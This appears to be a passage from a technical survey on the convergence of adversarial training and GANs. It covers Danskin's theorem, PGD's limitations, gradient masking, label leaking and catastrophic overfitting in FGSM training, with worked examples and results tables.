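With the optimal discriminator, the generator provably comes within any small distance $\delta$ of the data if the data's two means are at least $\delta$ apart, the generator's two means start at least $\delta$ apart, and all four means lie between $-C$ and $C$. Convergence can be very slow when $C$ is large, because the first gradients may be as small as $e^{-C^2}$, which is about $10^{-11}$ for $C = 5$.

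The simulations set the real means at −0.5 and 0.5 and started the generator from a grid of positions between −1 and 1, with 120 random discriminators for each position and 3,000 updates per run. Training with the optimal discriminator always recovered the real means unless the generator's two means started out equal, in which case they can never separate. Training both players with gradient steps failed more than half the time. Unrolling, which lets the generator anticipate several discriminator updates, failed less often but was still unreliable with five steps.

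One cause is what Li and colleagues call discriminator collapse. Suppose one of the discriminator's intervals lies where generated samples are denser than real ones. This interval lowers the discriminator's score, so gradient steps shrink it to zero width. The interval then cannot grow again and gives the generator no gradient. Running many discriminator steps against a fixed generator does not prevent this, and in their example it causes the collapse, even though a much better pair of intervals exists elsewhere.

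The number of steps an adversary takes is therefore a poor measure of its strength. A reply close to the global optimum helped the generator here, but more steps from the same starting point can lead to a worse reply.

Li and colleagues prove that away from the solution, and with the generator's means kept apart, the gradient under an optimal discriminator has a positive lower bound. The perfect discriminators of Arjovsky and Bottou left the generator with no gradient, but Li and colleagues study normal distributions, which overlap everywhere. A globally optimal adversary is useful when its loss still gives the generator a gradient towards the solution, as it does here and for the critic with limited slope.

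The learner must also move gradually. An appendix by Arora and colleagues describes a game in which both players make exact best responses and never settle. The real data are three equally likely points, spaced evenly around a circle. The generator places three points, and the discriminator places three narrow peaks that reward the generator for landing on them. If both choose the three real points, neither can gain by moving, so the game has an equilibrium.

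If all three generated points start on one real point, the discriminator's best response puts its peaks near the other two real points, and one of these must get at least two peaks. The generator then moves all its points to that real point. The discriminator moves its peaks away again, and the generated points jump together from one real point to another forever. In the theorem of Li and colleagues, the generator avoids these jumps by taking a small step after each discriminator response.

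### R3GAN

Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, built a GAN called R3GAN around a convergence result. Its loss compares samples in pairs:

$$\mathbb{E}_{z, x}\big[f\big(D(G(z)) - D(x)\big)\big], \qquad f(t) = -\log(1 + e^{-t}).$$

The discriminator maximises this loss, so with these signs a high score marks a sample as generated. Because the loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, the generator cannot succeed by moving all its samples just past a single boundary. Huang and colleagues cite an earlier proof that this pairwise loss has no bad local minima where the generator misses parts of the data, while the standard loss has exponentially many. But gradient descent may not find a downhill path to the solution even if one exists, and Huang and colleagues prove that training with the pairwise loss alone does not always converge.

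They add $R_1$ and a matching penalty $R_2$ on the discriminator's slope at generated samples. Their main theoretical claim is that training with the pairwise loss converges locally under either penalty, given assumptions similar to those of Mescheder and colleagues. The proof shows that all the relevant eigenvalues have negative real parts.

They tested the loss on StackedMNIST, a dataset with 1,000 equally common image categories, using the same small network each time. The KL divergence in the table measures how far the generator is from producing every category equally often.

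| Loss and penalties | Categories produced | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, $R_1$ only | Training diverged | – |
| Pairwise, $R_1$ only | Training diverged | – |
| Standard, $R_1$ and $R_2$ | 693 | 0.927 |
| Pairwise, $R_1$ and $R_2$ | 1,000 | 0.078 |

With $R_1$ alone, the pairwise loss meets the conditions for local convergence, but Huang and colleagues found that training still diverged for every $\gamma$ they tried from 0.1 to 100. Each time, the discriminator's gradient exploded on generated samples. They suggest that early in training, far from the equilibrium, a powerful discriminator can satisfy a gradient penalty on real data while its gradient on generated data grows unchecked. Penalizing the gradient on both real and generated data fixed this in their experiments, but no theorem guarantees convergence from an ordinary starting point.

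The full R3GAN also performed well on photographs. Its FID on 256-by-256 faces was 2.75, compared with 3.78 for StyleGAN2, a widely used earlier GAN, and it reached 1.96 on CIFAR-10. However, these scores do not isolate the effect of the loss. In shorter training runs on faces, a stripped-down StyleGAN2 had an FID of 12.46. Switching to the new loss lowered this to 11.65, and modernising the networks lowered it further to 7.05. According to Huang and colleagues, the main benefit of the loss was that it made training stable enough to replace the old architecture. They had not yet tested the method on ImageNet above 64-by-64 pixels.

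## The gradient a classifier gets from a near-optimal attacker

Adversarial training uses PGD to find a perturbation $\hat\delta$, then takes a gradient step on $L(\theta, x + \hat\delta, y)$ with $\hat\delta$ fixed, as if the attacked input were ordinary data. The worst perturbation can change when $\theta$ changes, and the gradient step doesn't account for this. Danskin's theorem (1966) gives conditions under which the gradient is still correct.

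### Danskin's theorem

For a single input, let $g(\theta, \delta) = L(\theta, x + \delta, y)$, and let $\phi(\theta) = \max_{\delta \in S} g(\theta, \delta)$ be the worst-case loss. Mądry and colleagues state the theorem under three conditions:

- The perturbation set $S$ is compact (for a set of images, closed and bounded).
- For every $\delta$ in $S$, $g$ is differentiable in $\theta$.
- The gradient $\nabla_\theta g(\theta, \delta)$ is continuous in $\theta$ and $\delta$ together.

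Then $\phi$ has a slope in every direction $h$, given by

$$\phi'(\theta; h) = \max_{\delta \in S^*(\theta)} h \cdot \nabla_\theta g(\theta, \delta),$$

where $S^*(\theta)$ is the set of all worst perturbations at $\theta$. If there is only one, $\delta^*$, then $\phi$ is differentiable and $\nabla\phi(\theta) = \nabla_\theta g(\theta, \delta^*)$. The classifier can therefore train on $x + \delta^*$ as if nobody had chosen it.

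The shift in $\delta^*$ does not contribute to the gradient because $\delta^*$ maximizes the loss. Either the loss is flat around $\delta^*$, so a small shift barely changes it, or the edge of $S$ keeps $\delta^*$ from moving.

The theorem guarantees that the gradient is correct, but not that it is large. A generator facing a perfect discriminator also gets the correct gradient of its objective, which is zero.

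### A linear example

For a linear classifier, the attacker's best perturbation has an exact formula. Let the correct label be +1, the margin be $m = w \cdot x$, and the loss be $\log(1 + e^{-m})$. With $x = (1, -1)$ and $w = (1, -2)$, the margin is 3. The best $\ell_\infty$ perturbation $\delta^*$ moves each coordinate by $\epsilon$ against the sign of its weight, which lowers the margin by $\epsilon(|w_1| + |w_2|) = 3\epsilon$ to $m' = 3 - 3\epsilon$. The gradient of the loss in $w$ is then $-\sigma(-m')(x + \delta^*)$, where $\sigma(-m')$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the wrong label after the attack.

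| $\epsilon$ | Attacked input | Worst-case margin | Loss | Gradient norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, −1) | 3 | 0.05 | 0.067 |
| 0.5 | (0.5, −0.5) | 1.5 | 0.20 | 0.129 |
| 1 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 1.5 | (−0.5, 0.5) | −1.5 | 1.70 | 0.578 |

At $\epsilon = 0.5$ the attacker halves the input, which alone would halve the gradient. But $\sigma(-m)$ rises from 0.047 to 0.182, so the gradient norm almost doubles. A stronger attacker therefore does not necessarily weaken the classifier's gradient. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ approaches 1 when the classifier is losing, as the generator's factor does in the non-saturating GAN loss but not in the minimax loss.

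The gradient vanishes at $\epsilon = 1$, where the attacker can erase the input completely, because the current weights already achieve the lowest possible loss, $\log 2$.

At $\epsilon = 1.5$ the gradient is the largest in the table but leads to a useless classifier. For any weights, the worst-case margin is at most $-0.5(|w_1| + |w_2|)$, so the optimum is $w = 0$, which gives both labels probability ½. One step with a learning rate of 1 moves the weights to about (0.59, −1.59), already closer to zero. (Small networks trained against PGD also end up ignoring their input, for reasons of capacity that a later section covers.)

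### Conditions that networks and PGD violate

The $\ell_\infty$ ball is compact, so the first condition holds. In most image classifiers, the loss is not differentiable everywhere, because ReLU units and max-pooling (which keeps only the largest of several values) give it corners. Mądry and colleagues argue that these corners have measure zero, so training should never land exactly on one. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* instead uses a version of the theorem that allows corners but still requires a globally optimal attack.

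The theorem also requires a perturbation that is worst in the whole of $S$, but PGD may stop at a local maximum. Mądry and colleagues reply that a local maximum is the global maximum over some smaller set $S'$, so the theorem applies to an attacker confined to $S'$. This shows that the step reduces the loss at the perturbation PGD found. But a perturbation outside $S'$ may already have a higher loss, and the same step could raise it further.

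A poor attack can leave the classifier with no gradient. In a one-dimensional example from *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023), the attacker has to maximise $\max(x', 0)^2$ for $x'$ between −1 and 1. The best choice is $x' = 1$, but the slope is zero at $x' = 0$. An attacker that stops there gives the classifier a zero update, although the worst-case loss is 1. In the minimax GAN, by contrast, a strong discriminator removes the generator's gradient.

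### What 100,000 random starts can show

Mądry and colleagues tested how much PGD's local maxima matter. They took five images from MNIST and five from CIFAR-10, started PGD from 100,000 random points around each, and ran it until the loss stopped rising. For each image, the final losses fell in a narrow range with no outliers. This was true of ordinary classifiers and of adversarially trained ones, whose losses were much lower.

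The maxima were about as far apart as random points in the $\ell_\infty$ ball, and the angles between them were near 90°. On the line between two maxima, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point. PGD therefore seems to find many different perturbations with similarly high loss, and Mądry and colleagues conjecture that no other gradient-based attack will do much better.

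They acknowledge that isolated maxima with much higher loss could still exist. A random search finds a maximum only if at least one of its starting points is in the region from which PGD climbs to it. If that region fills a millionth of the ball, 100,000 random starts will all miss it about 90% of the time. A region can easily be that small in a space with hundreds of dimensions. For example, if 20 pixels must each start in the correct half of their range, the region fills only about a millionth of the ball.

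Ten images are also a small sample. On the full MNIST test set, their classifier's robust accuracy was 91.8% against a single 100-step run of the attack and 89.3% against 20 restarts, so the starting point decided whether the attack succeeded for about 2.5% of the images.

### Several worst perturbations at once

If many perturbations maximize the loss, Danskin's theorem no longer gives a single gradient. *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game* also reports perturbations that are far apart but have similar losses, and concludes that the attacker's solution is typically not unique.

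Mądry and colleagues had claimed, in a corollary to Danskin's theorem, that if $\bar\delta$ is any worst perturbation and $h = \nabla_\theta g(\theta, \bar\delta)$ is not zero, then a small enough step along $-h$ lowers $\phi$. They showed that the slope of $\phi$ along $h$ is at least $\|h\|^2$ and inferred that $\phi$ must fall in the opposite direction. That inference works for differentiable functions, but the slopes in Danskin's theorem are one-sided. The slope along $-h$ is the maximum of $-h \cdot \nabla_\theta g(\theta, \delta)$ over all the worst perturbations, and it is positive if any of their gradients has a negative inner product with $h$.

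Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, disproved the corollary with a counterexample. Cevher (2023), in *Adversarial machine learning and generative adversarial networks*, a set of lecture slides by one of the co-authors, gives a simple version:

$$\phi(\theta) = \max_{\delta \in [-1, 1]} \theta\delta = |\theta|.$$

At $\theta = 0$, every $\delta$ maximises the loss. If the attacker returns $\delta = 1$, the gradient is 1, and a gradient step raises the loss from 0 to $\eta$, however small the learning rate $\eta$ is.

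This is the one-parameter Wasserstein GAN from the previous section, with the critic's slope capped at 1. Its generator stayed within one step of the solution, so the failure did little harm. At $\theta = 0$, no step could have lowered the loss.

A second parameter makes the problem more serious. Let $g(\theta, \delta) = \theta_1 + 2\delta\theta_2$ with $\delta$ between −1 and 1, so that $\phi(\theta) = \theta_1 + 2|\theta_2|$. At $\theta = (0, 0)$ every $\delta$ is again a maximiser. Training on $\delta = 1$ gives the gradient (1, 2), and a gradient descent step with step size $\eta$ changes $\phi$ by $-\eta + 4\eta = 3\eta$. Training on $\delta = 0$ gives the gradient (1, 0), and a step with the same step size lowers $\phi$ by $\eta$. Whether the step improves the classifier therefore depends on which of the equally bad perturbations the attacker chooses.

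Exact ties of this kind are rare. Under Danskin's conditions $\phi$ is locally Lipschitz, and such functions are differentiable at almost every $\theta$. But a gradient step taken near a tie can also increase $\phi$, because the step has finite size. At $\theta = (0, 0.01)$ the only maximiser is $\delta = 1$ and $\phi$ is 0.02. A step with $\eta = 0.1$ leads to $(-0.1, -0.19)$, where the attacker switches to $\delta = -1$ and $\phi$ rises to 0.28. Training may also push a classifier towards such points, since lowering the loss at the worst perturbation brings it closer to the loss at the next worst.

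Linear classifiers have some protection because their loss is convex in the weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) explains that the gradient at any one maximiser is then a subgradient of $\phi$. A small enough step against a subgradient brings the weights closer to a minimiser, even when the step raises the loss, provided a minimiser exists and the weights are not already at one. Deep networks have no such guarantee because their loss is not convex in their parameters.

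As a remedy, Latorre and colleagues propose Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), which uses several adversarial examples for each input. As *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes it, DDi computes the parameter gradient at each example and searches for the best weighted combination, with non-negative weights that sum to 1. In the two-parameter example, equal weights on the gradients at $\delta = 1$ and $\delta = -1$ give (1, 0), which does lower $\phi$.

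On CIFAR-10, Latorre and colleagues found that DDi raised robustness faster than PGD early in training and was more stable. Those networks had smooth activation functions and no batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's values using statistics from each batch. With ReLU and batch normalisation, ordinary PGD training still did better, and Latorre and colleagues say that current theory cannot explain why. Cevher concludes in his lecture that the lack of a descent direction does not seem to matter in practice. The corollary is false, but these experiments give little reason to think that this limits the robustness of standard networks.

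### The same question for GANs

A GAN generator also updates against a fixed opponent. Munk, Harvey and Wood (2020) ask when this gives the correct gradient in *Assisting the Adversary to Improve GAN Training*. Let $h(\theta, \psi)$ be the GAN objective for generator parameters $\theta$ and discriminator parameters $\psi$, and let $M(\theta) = \max_\psi h(\theta, \psi)$. By their Theorem 1, if $M$ is differentiable at $\theta$, and $h$ is differentiable in $\theta$ for every optimal discriminator, then $\nabla M(\theta) = \nabla_\theta h(\theta, \psi^*)$ for any optimal discriminator $\psi^*$.

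With $\psi^*$ fixed, the difference $M(\theta') - h(\theta', \psi^*)$ is never negative and equals 0 at $\theta' = \theta$, so it has a minimum there and its gradient is zero. This holds for any number of maximisers, and the same reasoning applies to an attacker. Several worst perturbations therefore cause no problem wherever $\phi$ is differentiable. The counterexample $|\theta|$ fails because it has a corner at 0.

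In GANs, the other assumption, differentiability, can fail instead. In the earlier example of a generated point between two real ones, the optimal critic has a kink at the generated point, so the objective for that critic is not differentiable in the generator's position and the theorem does not apply.

Munk and colleagues regard a more basic assumption as the main problem. They write that the discriminator is "essentially never" optimal in practice, partly because it gets so few updates, and the size of the resulting error in the generator's gradient is unknown. They add a penalty to the generator's loss,

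$$\lambda \, \|\nabla_\psi h(\theta, \psi)\|^2,$$

which is zero when the discriminator's own gradient is zero. This steers the generator towards points where the current discriminator is closer to optimal. It improved FID on MNIST, CelebA and CIFAR-10, each with a different GAN. A zero gradient does not prove that a discriminator is optimal, however, and an optimal one can have a non-zero gradient if its parameters are at the edge of their permitted range, as happens with weight clipping.

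### Measuring how far an attack has converged

An attacker's best perturbation is usually at the edge of its permitted range, so the size of its gradient is a poor measure of convergence. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, replace it with the first-order stationary condition (FOSC). For an attacked input $\hat x$ within $\epsilon$ of the original $x$, it is

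$$c(\hat x) = \max_{\|x' - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} (x' - \hat x) \cdot \nabla_x L(\theta, \hat x, y) = \epsilon \|\nabla_x L(\theta, \hat x, y)\|_1 - (\hat x - x) \cdot \nabla_x L(\theta, \hat x, y).$$

This is the most the loss could still rise inside the permitted set if it were linear around $\hat x$. It is zero when every pixel either has zero slope or has already moved by the full $\epsilon$ in the direction of its slope. In the linear example with $\epsilon = 0.5$, it is about 0.071 at the clean input and exactly 0 after one FGSM step.

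A value of zero does not guarantee a strong attack. In the example with $\max(x', 0)^2$, the attacker that stops at $x' = 0$ also has $c = 0$. The measure also shrinks with the gradient, so it can be small because the loss is nearly flat around the attacked input.

Wang and colleagues trained an eight-layer network on CIFAR-10 with $\epsilon = 8/255$ and sorted attacked test images by their value of $c$. As $c$ decreased, the loss rose and accuracy fell, both roughly linearly. They also trained classifiers against 20-step PGD with different step sizes. Steps of $\epsilon/2$ or $\epsilon/4$ produced the most robust classifiers, and with these steps the values of $c$ in the last epoch were more concentrated near zero. The distributions of the loss were almost the same for every step size, so $c$ predicted robustness better than the loss did. Raising the number of steps from 10 to 40, with steps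 of $\epsilon/6$, made little difference. Twelve steps of that size in one direction are enough to cross the whole ball.

PGD reached low values of $c$ easily early in training and less easily later. Wang and colleagues suspected that the classifier was overfitting to strong attacks at the start. They replaced PGD with FGSM for the first 20 of 120 epochs, and the final classifier became more robust. The share of late-training attacks with $c$ below 0.1 rose from under 30% to over 35%. Because they changed only the early attack, the comparison is good evidence that strong attacks at the start were unnecessary in this setting. It is weaker evidence that overfitting was the cause, since a flatter or more linear loss early in training would also produce low values of $c$.

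Their method, dynamic adversarial training, sets a threshold for each epoch $t$,

$$c_t = \max\Big(c_{\max} - \frac{t\,c_{\max}}{T'},\, 0\Big),$$

and stops PGD on each image once its $c$ falls to the threshold. The starting value $c_{\max}$ is about the average for a weak attack such as FGSM, and the threshold reaches zero at epoch $T'$, shortly before training ends. Wang and colleagues report that this significantly improved robustness over standard PGD training.

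They also give a convergence guarantee for this method that requires only approximate maximisers. One case shows how a small $c$ can control the error in the classifier's gradient. Suppose that the loss is $\mu$-strongly concave in the input around the attack, meaning that it curves downwards at a rate of at least $\mu$ in every direction, and that this region contains the best attack $x^*$. Strong concavity then gives

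$$\mu \|x^* - \hat x\|^2 \le (x^* - \hat x) \cdot \nabla_x L(\theta, \hat x, y) \le c(\hat x).$$

The attack is therefore within $\sqrt{c/\mu}$ of the best one. If the parameter gradient changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance in the input, the error in the gradient is at most $K\sqrt{c/\mu}$. Reducing $c$ to a quarter halves this bound, but while $c$ stays above zero, some error may remain however long training lasts.

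Strong concavity is a restrictive assumption for image classifiers. A ReLU network is linear on each of many small regions of its input space, and cross-entropy is convex in the network's logits. The loss is therefore convex within each region, not strongly concave, so this argument does not cover standard ReLU classifiers.

### Convergence on separable data

In *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks*, Mianjy and Arora prove stronger results for two-layer networks on linearly separable data by changing what the attacker maximises. They reflect the loss about the origin, which for the logistic loss at margin $m$ turns $\log(1 + e^{-m})$ into $-\log(1 + e^{m})$. The new objective is concave in the margin and remains steep when the classifier is confidently correct. At a margin of 3, its slope is −0.95, compared with −0.05 for the original. With this change, they prove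 that the PGD attack converges, and for linearly separable data they bound the number of training iterations for networks of any width and initialisation.

Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, remove the attacker's errors altogether by studying linear classifiers, where the worst-case loss has the exact form

$$\sum_i \log\big(1 + e^{-y_i w \cdot x_i + \epsilon \|w\|_1}\big).$$

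They assume that some classifier keeps a positive margin on every example under attack. For any constant step size, they prove that gradient descent turns the weights towards the direction with the largest worst-case margin, and that the error in direction after $t$ steps is at most of order $\ln\ln t / \ln t$. An earlier result gave a bound of only $1/\sqrt{\ln t}$ and required step sizes exponentially small in the square root of the dimension.

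A two-point example shows that their new rate cannot be improved in general. Both points have label +1, with $x_1 = (\tfrac12, \tfrac14)$, $x_2 = (\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ and $\epsilon = \tfrac14$. The best direction is (1, 0). When both weights are positive, the attacker can reduce the second coordinate of $x_1$ to zero, so only $x_2$ contributes to the gradient for the second weight. That contribution shrinks during training but never changes sign. The first weight grows like $4\ln t$ and the second like $4\ln\ln t$, so the ratio of the second to the first falls very slowly. It is about 0.19 after a million steps and 0.12 after a trillion.

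For a fixed dataset, the worst-case loss itself falls roughly as $1/t$. But Feng and Paudice also show that no single rate holds for all datasets. For any $\epsilon > 0$ and any number of steps $T$, there is a dataset on which the loss after $T$ steps is still above its minimum by an amount that depends only on $\epsilon$. The loss also rises infinitely often on the way to its minimum, whereas in ordinary training on separable data it eventually falls at every step, and large steps can speed up convergence. The kinks in $\|w\|_1$ are a likely reason for the difference. The attacker reverses its perturbation of a coordinate whenever the weight on that coordinate changes sign, much as in the example with $\theta_1 + 2|\theta_2|$.

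Feng and Paudice measured sharpness, the largest curvature of the loss in the parameters, for neural networks. In ordinary training with step size $\eta$, sharpness rises and then hovers near $2/\eta$, the level above which gradient descent on a quadratic function diverges. In adversarial training, it rose at first, then oscillated and drifted well below that level across different architectures, datasets and attacks. They kept the adversarial examples fixed when computing the curvature, as is standard, so a low value does not rule out sudden rises in the worst-case loss when the attacker switches from one perturbation to another.

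## How a weak attacker produces false robustness

Training against FGSM can lower the loss by making the classifier harder to fool or by changing its gradient so that FGSM produces harmless perturbations. In the second case, the classifier does well on the attacked training images, but damaging perturbations remain in the allowed set and a better attack finds them.

### One gradient step in the wrong direction

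Take an image with a single pixel, which the attacker may change by any $d$ between −1 and 1. Suppose the loss after the change is

$$\ell(d) = 1 + 0.1d - d^3.$$

The clean loss is 1 and the slope at $d = 0$ is 0.1. FGSM uses only the sign of that slope, so it moves to $d = 1$, where the loss is 0.1. The attacked image is easier to classify than the clean one. The largest loss, 1.9, is in the opposite direction, at $d = -1$.

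Small gradient steps from zero do little better. The slope is $0.1 - 3d^2$, so PGD stops near $d = 0.18$, where the slope reaches zero and the loss is 1.01. Restarts solve the problem because PGD climbs to the maximum at $d = -1$ from any starting point below −0.18. A uniformly random start falls in that range about 41% of the time, so ten random starts would all miss the maximum only about 0.5% of the time.

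### The degenerate minimum

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, showed that this can be an optimal outcome of training. Training on FGSM examples replaces the worst-case loss with

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(\theta, x_{\text{FGSM}}, y)\big].$$

If the classifier is flexible enough, this objective has at least two very different global minima. At one, no allowed perturbation raises the loss much. At another, called degenerate, the loss is low at $x_{\text{FGSM}}$ but high at some other allowed point, as in the cubic example.

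*Ensemble Adversarial Training: Attacks and Defenses* (2018) tested an Inception v3 image classifier from *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) for the degenerate minimum. At this minimum, a classifier weakens the attack it trains against instead of becoming robust. The classifier had trained on ImageNet against a variant of FGSM that takes one step towards the label the classifier considers least likely, with $\epsilon$ up to 16/256. On 1,000 test images, this single step reached 19% of an iterative attack's loss on an ordinary Inception v3, but only 7% on the adversarially trained one. The cosine similarity between the two attacks' perturbations was 0.13 on the ordinary model and 0.02 on the adversarially trained one.

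The adversarially trained classifier's gradients pointed in directions that did not help the attack, even though damaging perturbations still existed. This is called gradient masking. A flat loss does not explain the failure, because the gradients were larger on average than the ordinary classifier's (0.17 against 0.10).

The table gives the error rates of both classifiers at $\epsilon = 16/256$.

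| Attack | Ordinary training | One-step adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| One step, using the classifier's own gradient | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| One step, using the gradient of another network (Inception v4) | 43.8% | 36.3% |
| Two steps, using the classifier's own gradient | 86.3% | 58.3% |
| Random step, then one gradient step | 80.0% | 64.8% |

The trained classifier looks almost as accurate against the one-step attack as on clean images. But perturbations computed on a different network cause more errors, and a random step followed by a gradient step raises its error to 64.8%. Two gradient steps raise the error less, so a random direction was a more effective first step for the attacker than the classifier's own gradient.

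The cubic example behaves similarly. A random half-step lands at $d = 0.5$ or $d = -0.5$, and the slope is negative at both. The remaining half-step then ends at 0 or −1, so this attack finds the true maximum half the time.

Training had made the attack itself weaker, rather than simply making the classifier immune to one type of perturbation. Tramèr and colleagues also tried perturbations computed on the classifier against Inception v4, which had no adversarial training. Inception v4's error rate was 31.1% on these perturbations, compared with 39.2% on perturbations computed on the ordinary Inception v3.

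Their remedy was to compute some of the training perturbations on other, fixed networks. These perturbations don't depend on the classifier's parameters, so training cannot weaken them. The highest error rate over a set of attacks transferred from unseen networks fell from 40.8% to 33.4%, while the clean error rose from 22.0% to 24.2%. However, the two-step attack and the random-step attack on the classifier's own gradient, which require access to its parameters, succeeded about as often as before.

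### Label leaking

An earlier warning sign was that some classifiers did better on attacked images than on clean ones. In one experiment in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, a classifier trained on FGSM examples correctly classified 76.6% of clean ImageNet images but 86.2% to 88.7% of images altered by FGSM.

The paper calls this label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its perturbation, so the perturbation can reveal the label. A label has leaked if the classifier correctly classifies an adversarial example computed with the true label but misclassifies a corresponding example computed without it. In an experiment without leaking, accuracy was 77.3% on clean images and between 72.0% and 73.4% on attacked ones. To avoid leaking, the paper recommends testing with one-step attacks that do not use the true label.

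*An Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness under Transfer Learning* (2019) gives the usual explanation, that FGSM's perturbations are predictable enough for a network to recognise. But *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports the same effect with attacks that never use the true label. It also reports a slightly negative correlation between input gradients at small perturbation sizes, and suggests that a step in the FGSM direction then lowers the loss, as it does in the cubic example.

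Withholding the true label from the attack therefore doesn't remove the degenerate minimum. The Inception v3 classifier was trained against an attack that targeted the least likely label and did not use the true one, yet it still masked its gradients.

### The course of catastrophic overfitting

FGSM training usually starts well. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) trained a ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network, on CIFAR-10 with $\epsilon = 8/255$. For more than 20 epochs, the average loss under PGD was never more than 5% above the loss under FGSM, so FGSM's single step was nearly as effective an attack as PGD's multiple steps. Then, around epoch 23, accuracy against PGD dropped from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy against FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%.

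Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, had named this collapse catastrophic overfitting. (Robust overfitting, a slower decline that also affects training against PGD, belongs to the next section.)

Because FGSM is exact only when the loss is close to linear, Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured how linear it was with the gradient alignment

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y),\,\eta}\Big[\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y),\, \nabla_x L(\theta, x + \eta, y)\big)\Big],$$

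where $\eta$ is a random point in the perturbation set. Alignment is 1 for a linear loss and about 0 when the gradients at nearby points are unrelated. It fell sharply in the ResNet at the moment of collapse. In the cubic example, the slope at a random point has the same sign as the slope at zero only 18% of the time, so the alignment is about −0.63.

Even a small network can be flexible enough to have a degenerate minimum. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also produced the collapse in a network with a single convolutional layer and a few filters, and found that even one filter could make the loss strongly non-linear near an image.

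Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved the network every 25 batches to track the collapse more closely. Robustness dropped over about 75 batches. In the 200 to 300 batches before the drop, the cosine between the training attack's direction and PGD's fell from 0.79 to 0.32. Accuracy on clean images did not signal the collapse. In one run, it rose from 73% to 80% over the same 100 batches in which accuracy against 10-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%. Once the attack stops working, the classifier is in effect training on clean images, which probably explains the rise.

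### Random starts and shorter steps

The simplest remedy is to start FGSM from a random point in the perturbation set. Wong and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with $\epsilon = 8/255$, measuring robust accuracy with 50 steps of PGD and 10 restarts. Robust accuracy was 0.00% after ordinary FGSM training and 44.01% with a random start. Increasing the step size to 10/255 raised it to 46.06%, but at 16/255 it collapsed again. Training against seven steps of PGD reached 50.69% but took 69 minutes instead of 12.

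In the cubic example, an attacker that starts at random and takes a step of 1.25 ends at the harmless point $d = 1$ only 18% of the time. Random starts help, possibly because they expose the classifier to more varied perturbations. FGSM from the clean image reaches only the corners of the $\ell_\infty$ ball, but from a random start it can also reach points inside it.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by training against a version of PGD that always ended at a corner. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, against 50.48% for ordinary PGD, so perturbations inside the ball were not necessary. They argue instead that a random start helps because it shortens the perturbation. For a step of size $\alpha$ on an image with $n$ numbers, the average length is at most

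$$\sqrt{n}\,\sqrt{-\frac{\alpha^3}{6\epsilon} + \frac{\alpha^2}{2} + \frac{\epsilon^2}{3}}.$$

With $\alpha = 1.25\epsilon$, this is $0.89\epsilon\sqrt{n}$, the same as moving every pixel by about 7/255. With $\alpha = 2\epsilon$, the step size at which the random start stopped working, it is $\epsilon\sqrt{n}$, the same as for ordinary FGSM. A linear approximation is usually more accurate over a shorter distance. In the cubic example, FGSM raises the loss whenever its step is below 0.32.

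They then removed the random start and reduced FGSM's step to 7/255. With early stopping, this gave 45.35% robust accuracy, almost the same as the 45.60% with a random start and much better than the 36.35% with a full step.

Random starts help only over a narrow range of perturbation sizes. In the same experiments, ordinary FGSM training worked up to $\epsilon = 6/255$ and random-start training worked up to 9/255, but the robust accuracy of random-start training was 0% at 10/255. Early stopping recovered some robustness at 16/255, where random-start training reached 22.24% robust accuracy, compared with 30.65% for training against 10-step PGD.

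Random steps also have to be large enough. Tramèr and colleagues trained a network on MNIST against their own random-step attack. The network correctly classified over 90% of the examples from that attack but only 18.0% of those from 20-step PGD. Wong and colleagues attribute the difference to a more restricted random step.

Shorter perturbations are unlikely to be the whole explanation. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) describes an alternative called N-FGSM, which uses larger noise and does not clip the result to the perturbation set. This makes perturbations longer, yet in Pan's comparison at $\epsilon = 8/255$, N-FGSM reached 47.8% robust accuracy, against 43.1% for random-start FGSM. Both figures are accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four strong attacks, for the checkpoint of each method that did best on validation data.

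### Gradient alignment and abnormal examples

Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed GradAlign, which adds a term to the training loss that rewards high gradient alignment. The term keeps the loss close to linear, so a full FGSM step remains a good attack. They report that GradAlign prevented collapse even at large perturbation sizes and performed nearly as well as training against 10-step PGD.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reported a conflicting result in a later comparison, *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*. All three of their GradAlign runs on CIFAR-10 at $\epsilon = 16/255$ collapsed. The best checkpoint had 25.0% accuracy against 50-step PGD, and the final one had 0%. Both groups used 18-layer residual networks, so the difference may come from the strength of the alignment term or the training schedule. At 8/255,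 GradAlign reached 48.0% under AutoAttack in Pan's comparison.

GradAlign is also slower than FGSM training because it needs extra gradients. Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation*, report that aligning the network's raw outputs instead of its gradients halves the training time and works better. They then dropped the alignment term and kept only the random noise, which they added to the image rather than to the perturbation.

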